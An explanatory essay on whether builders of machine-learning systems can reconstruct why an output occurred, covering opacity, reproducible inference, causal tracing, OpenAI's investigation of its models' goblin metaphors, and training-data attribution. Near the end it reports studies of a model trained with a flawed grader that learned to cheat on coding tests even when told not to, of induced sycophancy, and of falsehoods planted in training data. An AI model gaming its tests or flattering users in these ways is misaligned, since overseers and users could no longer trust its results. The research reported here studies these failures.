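# Can the builders of machine-learning systems reconstruct why an output occurred?

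## What the builders of a trained model can and cannot see

In machine learning, a computer works out how to do a task from examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. Banks use it to score loan applicants, and chatbots such as ChatGPT depend on it. The people who build these systems can look at every number inside them, but they often cannot say why a system refused one applicant and accepted another, or why a chatbot gave one answer rather than another. Researchers call this the black box problem.

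Zednik (2019) pointed out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that engineers have trouble fixing a system's mistakes when they do not know why it made them, and that regulators have trouble checking whether such a system handles people's data fairly. Sometimes a system cannot be used at all because no one can explain its decisions. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he is describing the limits of his own company's products.

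### A rule that somebody wrote

Imagine a bank that decides on loans with a rule that an employee wrote by hand:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

Suppose a bank gives loan applicants 2 points for every £10,000 of income, takes off 3 for each missed payment, and lends to anyone who scores 3 or more. An applicant who earns £40,000 and has missed 2 payments scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the bank refuses. Anyone who has the rule can see why. The missed payments took off 6 points, and with one fewer the applicant would have scored 8 − 3 = 5 and got the loan. The rule also covers people who have never applied. A missed payment takes off 3 points whatever the applicant earns, and an extra £15,000 of income makes up for it. If the bank comes to think the penalty is too harsh, it can reduce the number of points taken off.

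In most ordinary software, a person wrote each line for a purpose, even if the program runs to millions of lines and its programmers have forgotten what some of the lines do. To take one of Amodei's examples, a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature.

### What builders choose and what training sets

The bank could instead train a system on its records of past borrowers' incomes, ages and addresses, and whether they repaid. The developers would choose the data and the architecture, or general layout of the calculation. They would also choose a training objective that measures how far the system's outputs are from the desired ones, and an algorithm for reducing that distance. As Zednik notes, they would not normally choose the numbers the system ends up using, so they would not fully determine how it solves the problem.

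Most current systems use some form of neural network. A network consists of many small calculating units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in numbers from the layer before and passes on its own results. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies one more simple step to the total, such as replacing anything below zero with zero. The weights are the strengths of the connections between neurons, and they stay the same from one input to the next once training is over. The results that the neurons produce while processing an input are called activations, and these change with each input.

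Training sets the weights, which typically begin as random numbers. The network processes an example, and the training program compares the result with the right answer. An algorithm then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have brought the result closer to that answer. It adjusts all the weights slightly to match, then repeats the process with more examples. Nobody chooses the value of any given weight or the intermediate steps the network uses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, early layers in a network that recognises images may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers faces or objects, without anyone having coded either.

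The builders of a language model decide much of its design and training, as a recent example shows. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a family of models that process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The developers redesigned the connections between layers and the mechanism by which the model relates distant parts of a text. They also assembled the text for pre-training, which came to 33 trillion tokens for the larger model. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns mainly by predicting the next token.

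DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding. Each learned first from selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs are scored and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Reward models produced the scores. A reward model is usually a trained network too, so it can judge outputs by a standard that nobody wrote down as a rule. Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to match the specialists. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are weights.

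DeepSeek's engineers say they constrained one group of connections because training had often become numerically unstable without the constraint, and compressed another part of the calculation to process long texts more efficiently. These reasons explain why the model trains well and runs efficiently, but not why it would answer a particular question in a particular way.

Western developers describe their position in similar terms. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company controls the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. Amodei cites Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener can influence roughly where a plant grows by choosing the species, watering it and putting up a trellis, but nobody can predict its exact shape.

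### From a prompt to an answer

A trained language model produces its answer one token at a time. It takes in the user's text as tokens, passes numbers through all its layers, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one token, usually by sampling, a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation to get the next one.

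A model that samples its output can answer the same question differently with the same weights. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.1, it will answer "no" about three times in ten. Any one "no" is then due partly to chance and partly to whatever in the weights and activations made its probability 0.3 rather than 0.03.

Many recent models write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube". A model with one compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose the coffee bean. Developers can read this working as easily as any other text, but it is also output. The model generates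 it token by token through the same layers as the final answer, so developers still have to explain what in the network made the words in each step likely.

The model is also rarely the whole product. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content, and some products add a filter that blocks harmful text. Programmers wrote parts of this surrounding software by hand and can read those parts just as the bank can read its credit rule. If a hand-written filter blocked an answer, the reason may be easy to find.

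### Why visible weights are hard to read

If the builders keep the records, they can look up the prompt, the weights, every activation, the probabilities and the tokens drawn. For some models, outsiders can see much of this as well. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its model Kimi K3, so anyone with enough disk space can look up any of them. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes.

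Looking up a trained network's weights does little to explain its output. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that researchers understand those lines and teach them to students. After training, the network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect all of them and every step of the calculation, so in that sense their description of the network is complete, but they could not say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at the weights.

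Size is the obvious obstacle. DeepSeek's larger model uses 49 billion of its parameters on any single token, and a person reading one a second would need about 1,550 years to get through them. But size is not the whole trouble, as a very small network shows. Suppose the bank replaces its rule with two neurons and an output:

- neuron A = income − missed payments, or 0 if that is negative
- neuron B = missed payments − 1, or 0 if that is negative
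- score = 2 × A − 3 × B

The applicant with an income of 4 and 2 missed payments now produces activations of 2 in neuron A and 1 in neuron B. The score is 4 − 3 = 1, and the bank again refuses. The formula still has a 2 and a −3 in it, but the −3 is no longer the price of a missed payment. That price now depends on who is asking:

| Applicant | Change | Hand-written rule | Two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|
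| Income 4 | From 2 missed payments to 1 | +3 | +5 |
| Income 4 | From 1 missed payment to 0 | +3 | +2 |
| Income 1 | From 2 missed payments to 1 | +3 | +3 |

The cause is the step that turns negative totals into zero. It switches a neuron off for some applicants but not others, so the effect of one weight depends on the inputs and the other weights. Mathematicians call such a calculation nonlinear. With two neurons, a patient person can still work through every case. Zednik thinks that when many parameters interact like this, it becomes almost impossible to understand or predict how a given input turns into an output.

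The toy network is also easier to interpret than a real one because its inputs have names. In a deep network, most neurons receive only the activations of other neurons, which nobody has labelled. Researchers who try to label them find that a neuron seldom has a single function. OpenAI reports that in ordinary networks each neuron connects to thousands of others and most seem to perform many distinct functions. Amodei describes the same finding at Anthropic, where a few neurons in language models represented a recognisable word or concept, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated ones. Amodei attributes this to networks spreading each concept over several neurons, which lets them express more concepts than they have neurons. A network's representation of "missed payments", for example, may therefore not correspond to any single weight or neuron.

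Lillicrap and Kording suspected that there may be no short rule to find. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go, despite a long tradition of instructional books. A network that recognises thousands of kinds of object has to store a lot of particular facts. Nobody could work out from a general principle that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns tend to hold them. Attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had stalled at around 100,000 parameters, still far too many for a person to follow.

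This was a conjecture. Lillicrap and Kording allowed that someone might find a language more compact than the weights for describing what a trained network does. Researchers have since learned to identify some of the steps inside much larger models, so the flat pessimism of 2019 is out of date. But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which reports some of that progress, also says that the strategies a model learns in training arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

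### Finding out and being told

This problem also affects people other than engineers. Zednik describes the people around an automated loan assessor. A bank teller enters the applicant's details, and a back-office employee uses the resulting risk estimate to make the decision, which affects the applicant. Software engineers maintain the system, and a regulator may want to check it for discrimination. They all might ask why the system produced a certain output, but the same answer would not suit them all. An engineer may want to know which internal quantities turned the inputs into the output, so as to change them, but a full list of weights would not help the applicant.

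The builders of a trained model have its code, data, weights and activations, and they can run it again with anything changed. One question is whether they can use all this to establish why a particular output occurred, well enough to predict what the model will do next and correct it when it goes wrong. Writers on the subject often call this intelligibility.

The other question, usually called explainability, is whether an applicant, a regulator or a user can get an accurate account of the output that they can use. Most of these people depend on what the builders choose to disclose, and companies keep much about their most advanced models private, partly to protect trade secrets. The bank may also be an outsider, since one company can train a model, another adapt it and a third use it on loan applications.

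The second question arises even with the hand-written credit rule, which its writer fully understands. The bank knows exactly why it refused the applicant with two missed payments, but it can still send a letter that gives no reason.

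## What it means to reconstruct why an output occurred

Suppose a rejected applicant asks why the bank's trained system turned down the loan, and the bank passes the question to its engineers. They could do four quite different things, and each would count as reconstructing why the output occurred:

- Replay: they run the system again under the same conditions and get the same refusal.
- Causal trace: they work out which internal steps produced the refusal, and test their account by changing those steps.
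- Reason: they account for the refusal in terms a person can use, such as "too many missed payments", and the account correctly predicts how the output would change if the input did.
- Training origin: they find the data, rewards or other training conditions that gave the system this behaviour.

"Why" is just as ambiguous in ordinary life. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) use the example "Why is that car red?" Someone could answer that it reflects light with wavelengths of about 625 to 740 nanometres, that somebody painted it red, or that red is its owner's favourite colour. All of these may be true, but which one is suitable depends on whether the question comes up in a physics lesson or a chat between friends. Similarly, telling an applicant that the algorithm's output was "no" is accurate but useless.

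Besold and Uckelman hold that an explanation must be relevant to the purpose of the question and help the person act in a more informed way, but need only be approximately true. Under that standard, an applicant could be given a plausible but wrong explanation. If a bank blames a refusal on missed payments, but its system would have refused the same applicant without any, the explanation is wrong. A reason must therefore correctly predict what the system would have done if the facts it cites had been different.

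### A network with two neurons

A very small network shows how far apart these achievements are. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- output = h1 + h2

The expression max(0, …) means "this number, or 0 if it is negative". With inputs of 5 and 2, h1 is 3 and h2 is 0, so the output is 3 + 0 = 3.

To replay this, a person enters 5 and 2 again and gets 3. Anyone with a sealed copy of the network could do that repeatedly without learning anything about what is inside.

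For a causal trace, the person has to look inside the network. The 3 seems to have come through h1, and the person can confirm this by forcing h1 to 0 and changing nothing else. The output then drops from 3 to 0. Forcing h2 to 0 makes no difference, because it was already 0.

Someone who had seen only this trace might conclude that the network subtracts the second number from the first. That rule works for 5 and 2, and for 9 and 4, but for 2 and 5 it predicts −3, while the network gives 3, this time through h2. The explanation that works is that the output is the gap between the two inputs. It gives the right answer for 2 and 5, for 9 and 9, and for 1,005 and 1,002, and people can use it without thinking about neurons. But no weight or activation in the network is labelled "gap", so a person has to find the pattern by comparing several runs or studying the formulas.

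Knowing the reason does not supply the trace either. Here is another network, with only one neuron:

- k = max(0, x1 − x2)
- output = 2 × k + x2 − x1

It gives the same output as the two-neuron network for every pair of inputs, so the same reason fits both. They come apart when someone interferes with them:

| Test | Network with h1 and h2 | Network with k |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs 5 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
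| Inputs 2 and 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Inputs 5 and 2, with h1 or k forced to 0 | 0 | −3 |

This difference matters to an engineer who wants to change the network, but not to a user who only wants to know what number will come out.

None of this shows where the network came from. Somebody may have typed the weights in by hand, or training may have found them from the temperatures on pairs of days or from pairs of prices, and the finished network would be the same. Knowing that it learned from temperatures would not be enough to determine how it works either, because the network with k fits all those examples equally well.

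### Why a replay can fail

Replaying the toy network is trivial, but replaying a chatbot's answer can be surprisingly hard. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write a language model's output as a function of everything that can affect it. Slightly simplified, their formula is:

output = F(prompt, seed; weights and code, deployment; batch)

The seed is a number that fixes the software's random draws. The deployment is the hardware and software that run the model, including their settings. The batch is mainly the set of other users' requests that the server processes at the same time. Engineers can be sure of a replay only if all of these are the same as before, or if they know that any difference does not matter.

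Sampling is the easiest cause of variation to control. Engineers can record the seed or have the software always choose the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding or setting the temperature to zero.

The prompt is harder to reconstruct, because the user's question is only part of the text a chatbot processes. The company may add its own instructions, earlier messages, and documents or web pages the system looked up. If a web page has changed since the system read it and nobody kept a copy, the engineers cannot rebuild the prompt.

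The weights may also have changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and gets a diagnosis. The developers then update the system, and it gives a different diagnosis for a second patient who is identical in every relevant respect. Two hospitals that update their copies separately can get conflicting diagnoses on the same day. Developers have good reason to make such updates, since a model's accuracy can fall when conditions stop resembling its training data. For example, a hospital may change its record-keeping software, or a celebrity's illness may bring in many more patients worried about a rare condition.

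Builders who keep a system's old weights can still reproduce a diagnosis it made before an update. Hatherley is more concerned with what he calls update opacity, which occurs when users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. Doctors learn from experience when to rely on a system, and what they learned may no longer predict what it does after an update. Hatherley cites evidence that people and systems working together become less accurate after an update until the users adjust.

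### Adding the same numbers in a different order

An answer can change even when the prompt and weights are the same and the software always takes the most probable token. The cause is rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

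- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first step gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the first step gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Three digits is only a slight exaggeration. Many language models run on a 16-bit format called BF16. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that 1.00012 becomes 1 in this format.

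Such errors are usually too small to change which token the model chooses, but they can change it when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run of a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the two runs differ by a word, the model calculates everything after it from different text, so the answers can become very different.

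Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, using greedy decoding. Results varied most for a small model that writes out its working. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points for its accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, neither varied on those problems.

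The order of addition can change on the same machine mainly because the size of the batch changes. To run quickly, the software divides up its sums differently for large and small batches. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, identified this cause. A common theory had been that the order depends on which of a graphics chip's many cores happens to finish first. The paper showed that this was mostly wrong. When the company repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, it got exactly the same result each time.

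Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model from Alibaba to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The responses included 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Of the 1,000 responses, 992 then continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the engineers substituted routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of this fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

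The slowdown from making answers reproducible has since shrunk a great deal. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request for a reproducible answer could cut a server's output by 56%, because it forced every other request in the batch through the slower routines as well. Developers used the method mostly for debugging and verification because, according to the paper, faster routines would need a lot of specialised work. By November, Xin and colleagues had a system that replays answers exactly and takes only 4% to 17% longer per token than normal. Without this system, they found, changing only the load on a standard server program changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

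Engineers still need to check that a "deterministic" setting is actually deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of two widely used server programs. With one small model from Google, every configuration produced some mismatches. They also compared the scores that a model gave possible next tokens while writing an answer with those it gave when reading the same answer back. In one configuration, only 5 of 384 comparisons matched exactly. This matters particularly to investigators who feed a recorded answer back into a model to study its activations. The differences may be too small to change a word, but the investigators are examining slightly different numbers from the ones that produced the answer. Qin and colleagues' own system passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, and they proved, under stated assumptions, that its scores do not depend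 on the batch or on how the server schedules its work.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact replay a "tractable engineering problem", and these results support this. They also show that a replay explains little. The order of addition could change the model's answer for Feynman's birthplace from "Queens" to "New York City" only because the model gave the two continuations nearly equal scores. A perfect replay would reproduce those scores every time but wouldn't explain why they were so close.

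### What opacity blocks

A system is opaque to a person who cannot know or understand what matters about how it works. Philosophers and social scientists have given several accounts of opacity, which do not all describe the same obstacle.

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, identified three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. The first is secrecy. An outsider without the weights cannot replay or trace an output, and usually cannot find out about the training data, though sending in many test cases may reveal a rough reason. The second is a lack of technical skill, which makes a trace useless to most applicants but need not stop them from understanding a reason in plain words. Neither should be a problem for the builders, who have the weights and can read code. The third source, the mismatch between the scale and complexity of the calculation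 and what a human mind can follow, does affect them. It doesn't prevent replay, because a computer can replay any calculation it could run in the first place, but it makes a trace hard to follow or turn into a reason.

The most influential philosophical definition of opacity concerns scientific computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought most simulations were essentially opaque to humans, because they involve so many fast calculations that no individual or group could examine every one. This opacity rules out a complete trace that people could follow themselves.

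Whether it rules out anything more depends on which elements are relevant. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that Humphreys faces a dilemma. If the elements are large stages of the calculation, there are few of them and scientists can know what each produced. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. Beisbart prefers to define opacity as the degree to which people find it difficult to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. On that definition, a missing reason counts as opacity even if somebody has recorded every step.

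Zednik keeps Humphreys's definition but makes relevance depend on the person and the question. An element is relevant if the person can cite it to explain the output or another step. This means that no system is opaque in itself. Users who know that the toy network gives the gap between two numbers can predict its output, so it is transparent to them for that purpose. It remains opaque to an engineer who wants to alter it and does not know whether it contains h1 and h2 or k.

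According to Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys later extended his view to machine learning, arguing that the representations a network forms in training may not translate into concepts that people use. This "representational opacity" makes it harder to find a reason for an output, and it could remain after engineers had traced every step. Ratti thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic about what this opacity means for science, because researchers keep control of other parts of a machine-learning system.

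Philosophers of science also distinguish three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the code ran on particular hardware and data. The Feynman experiment shows why run transparency is distinct from the other two. An engineer could know the algorithm and every line of code and still not know the order in which a busy server had added numbers for one answer. Without run transparency, engineers may be unable to replay an output or trace it accurately. When they can't say why an output occurred, they more often lack functional transparency, because training has produced a way of solving the problem that nobody can yet describe.

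Anders Søgaard distinguishes inference opacity from training opacity. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) quote his definitions in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. A model has inference opacity when experts cannot say, upon inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has training opacity when they cannot say, upon inspection, how in general its parameters resulted from its training data. The toy network has no inference opacity for anyone who can follow its three lines, but nobody could tell from those lines whether it had learned from temperatures or prices. Because both definitions cover only what experts can say upon inspection, experts who cannot explain a model by looking at it may still learn something by changing its steps and watching what happens.

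### Whether full access is enough

Several premises, some weaker than others, underlie the argument that builders can in principle explain everything their system does because they have full access to it.

The question assumes that the builders have full access. They have the weights and the code, but they have the complete prompt, the seed and the old versions of the model only if somebody saved them. Saving them takes storage and may raise privacy problems, but without them an exact reconstruction may be impossible. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from those that are opaque in principle. Some of what they call opacity in principle is due to poor records or unfinished science. They count systems that can rewrite their own programs while running as opaque in principle,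 but builders who kept a copy of every version could find out exactly which code had been running. They also include cases where the relevant mathematics is not yet known, which more research might change.

The next premise is that builders with full access can replay any output. This is now largely true if they have kept the records and use suitable software, though making outputs replayable slows the service somewhat.

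The builders of a large model can trace an output, but the trace is always open to revision because they can't test every combination of neurons. During a replay, they can record every activation, change any one of them and see how the output responds. Testing each neuron in turn would take a lot of computation for a large model, but it could be done. However, changing one neuron at a time can miss a cause. If two neurons carry the same signal and the next step takes the larger of the two, switching off either one has no effect, though switching off both would. To be certain of catching every such case, the builders would have to test combinations. Switching just 300 neurons on and off in every possible combination would take 2^300 runs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so builders have to choose which combinations to test.

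The weakest premise is that a complete trace would provide the reason. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody would know how to find the water's turbulence or temperature in it. Those concepts came from elsewhere. A person looking at the trace of a trained network may also lack the concept needed to make sense of it. For example, someone who had never thought of a gap between two numbers might not see what h1 and h2 were doing.

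There may also be no short reason to find, as Lillicrap and Kording suspected, and counting shows how that could happen. Suppose a bank describes each applicant by 10 yes-or-no facts. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 possible applicants and 2^1,024 possible rules for deciding which to approve. At 8 bits per character, there are at most 2^800 sentences of up to 100 characters, so almost all of the rules have no description that short. Trained networks learn from data with patterns in it, so many of them may be much easier to describe than a random rule, but full access to a particular network does not guarantee that it has a short description.

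Finding a reason for a single output can be easier than describing the whole system. Even with the bank's two-neuron network, the builders can truthfully tell a refused applicant how much higher the score would have been with one fewer missed payment. This statement is short and useful to the applicant, but it would mislead anyone who assumed that removing a second missed payment would raise the score by the same amount.

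Insisting that all this is possible "in principle" doesn't help much either. Humphreys called it a "philosophical fantasy" to imagine a computer that could calculate every state instantly, since what matters is what people can do with real machines. Zednik takes the impossibility Humphreys describes to be practical too, a limit set by people's time, money and computing power. On that reading, better tools can turn some of today's impossible explanations into difficult ones, although they cannot recover a prompt that nobody saved or shorten a rule that has no shorter form.

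## Tracing a behaviour back to training

Builders can look for the training origin of a behaviour without working out what happens inside the network. They can search the data, the reward signals and samples of the model's writing from different stages of training for anything that might have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of this kind into why ChatGPT's models had started regularly putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

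### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The first evidence came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. These counts showed that the researcher had noticed a real pattern, but not whether the model had changed or people had started asking it different questions. OpenAI did not find the figures especially alarming at the time.

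A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase. OpenAI found that many of the goblins appeared in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", a personality setting in ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many as an average response without the setting. If the models had simply picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly. But this did not yet point to training, because the setting added prompt instructions to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might have been enough to produce the goblins. People who want a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

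OpenAI suspected training because the habit had grown from one model to the next. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the answers containing these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Since the answers were to the same tasks, the choice of topic cannot explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the word, because answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same answer again, but it does not report doing this.

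The reward could explain the goblins in Nerdy responses, but a third of the mentions came from elsewhere, and OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt. The company therefore tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without that prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, so the prompt could not be the whole explanation. OpenAI concluded that the evidence "suggests" the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. This caution is warranted because both rates could have risen for another reason, such as other data used in training at the time. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward would have tested this, but OpenAI reports no such run.

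OpenAI also proposed a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, and training on some of those answers made the model still more likely to mention them. Developers had reused the answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate selected examples. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Training on these examples could have reinforced the habit, but the search does not show how much of it came from the feedback loop.

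OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, which is further evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Such an instruction can suppress the words but does not change the weights. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the fix, which would be a better test of its explanation.

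Even if the explanation is correct, it accounts for a tendency to mention goblins, not for any single mention. After a rise of 175%, there are 275 mentions for every 100 at the old rate, and the counts cannot show which 100 would have appeared anyway. A particular mention may result from the user's question, the instructions in the prompt, the trained habit or random sampling, and usually from several of these at once.

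### Testing the spread in small models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran some of the controlled experiments that OpenAI's account lacks, using much smaller models. They trained each model to mention goblins under one system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question), then tested it under others. When they trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained this way mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and in 50.5% on average under the others.

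The result was very different when the researchers trained the habit under a prompt with the Nerdy wording. The habit remained mostly limited to that prompt, where its rate was about 62 percentage points higher than under the others. So training a habit under one playful prompt does not automatically produce the transfer that OpenAI inferred.

Zhao and colleagues think a habit spreads more easily to other prompts when the training prompt puts the model in a state close to its default one, and that earlier training can bring the two states closer. In one experiment, they trained models to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained them under other prompts to be sycophantic by confirming users' wrong solutions. The gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and other prompts was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin stage. OpenAI's models go through many stages of training,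 so something similar may have happened to them.

These habits came from imitating examples, whereas the Nerdy reward worked through reinforcement learning. But Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems with a flawed grader, which accepted a fake test in place of a correct solution. The model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. A habit learned through rewards can spread beyond the prompt it was learned under. This makes OpenAI's inference plausible but doesn't confirm it.

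### Estimating the effect of one example

The most direct way to test whether particular training data caused a behaviour is to remove that data and retrain the model. *DATE-LM* (2025) did this with false statements planted in training data, some of which replaced Italy with Canada. The researchers removed the ten examples that attribution methods ranked as most influential for each falsehood and retrained the model, which then repeated the falsehoods less often. Retraining a large model once for every document it learned from is impractical, so attribution methods have to estimate the rankings.

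Many of these estimates use influence functions, which approximate how an output would change if the developers removed one training example and trained the model again. Suppose a bank predicts how many payments a new borrower will miss by averaging four past borrowers, who missed 1, 1, 1 and 5. The prediction is 8 ÷ 4 = 2. Without the fourth borrower, it would be 3 ÷ 3 = 1, so the true effect of removing that borrower is −1.

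The influence function avoids the full recalculation by estimating the effect of removing a borrower from the effect of a very small change. If the fourth borrower counts as 0.99 of a person, the prediction becomes (3 + 4.95) ÷ 3.99, or about 1.9925, a drop of 0.0075. Removing the whole borrower is a change 100 times as large, so the estimated effect is −0.75. The estimate picks out the right borrower but understates the effect, because the prediction falls faster as the borrower's weight shrinks.

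For a neural network, the usual formula is:

influence = g(output) × H⁻¹ × g(example)

Here g(example) is the gradient, a list of how much a small change in each weight would alter the model's error on the training example. g(output) is the same list for the output under investigation. If the two lists are similar, the changes that helped the model learn the example probably also made the output more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how the error on all the training data curves as the weights change. Including it corrects for how the rest of the data would counteract changes to the weights.

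Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, explain why this formula fits neural networks badly. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, but developers rarely train large networks that long. The Hessian also has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries. Researchers use approximations instead. The crudest ignores the Hessian and just compares gradients, while a more faithful one, K-FAC, builds an approximate Hessian from much smaller tables.

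Because the starting weights and the order of the data are random, training twice on the same data can produce two different models. *f-INE* (2025) found that popular influence scores were inconsistent when only the order of the data changed. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how a dataset affects the range of outputs over many training runs. This is useful for studying a training method, but a company investigating its chatbot usually wants to know about the one model it released.

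In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) hold the starting weights and the order of the data fixed. They then work backwards through the training run, adding up how much each example contributed to the output at each step. This gives the exact influence function for that model, but the function measures the effect of a tiny change, and removing an example entirely is a larger one.

### How accurate the estimates are

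To test their method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model and compared its actual error on a test question with the error they had predicted. Across different random removals, the correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, where 1 is perfect. Two leading older methods did no better than chance. The test covered only the data used to fine-tune Gemma, not the far larger pre-training data. The predictions also generally got worse as the researchers removed more data.

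This method is hard to use on a commercial chatbot mainly because explaining one output takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the computing needed for large sets of outputs by tracing combinations of them together, but the language model they tested had only 92 million parameters. The method also requires smooth training, in which a small change to the data has a small and regular effect. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the validity of its results depended on the training recipe.

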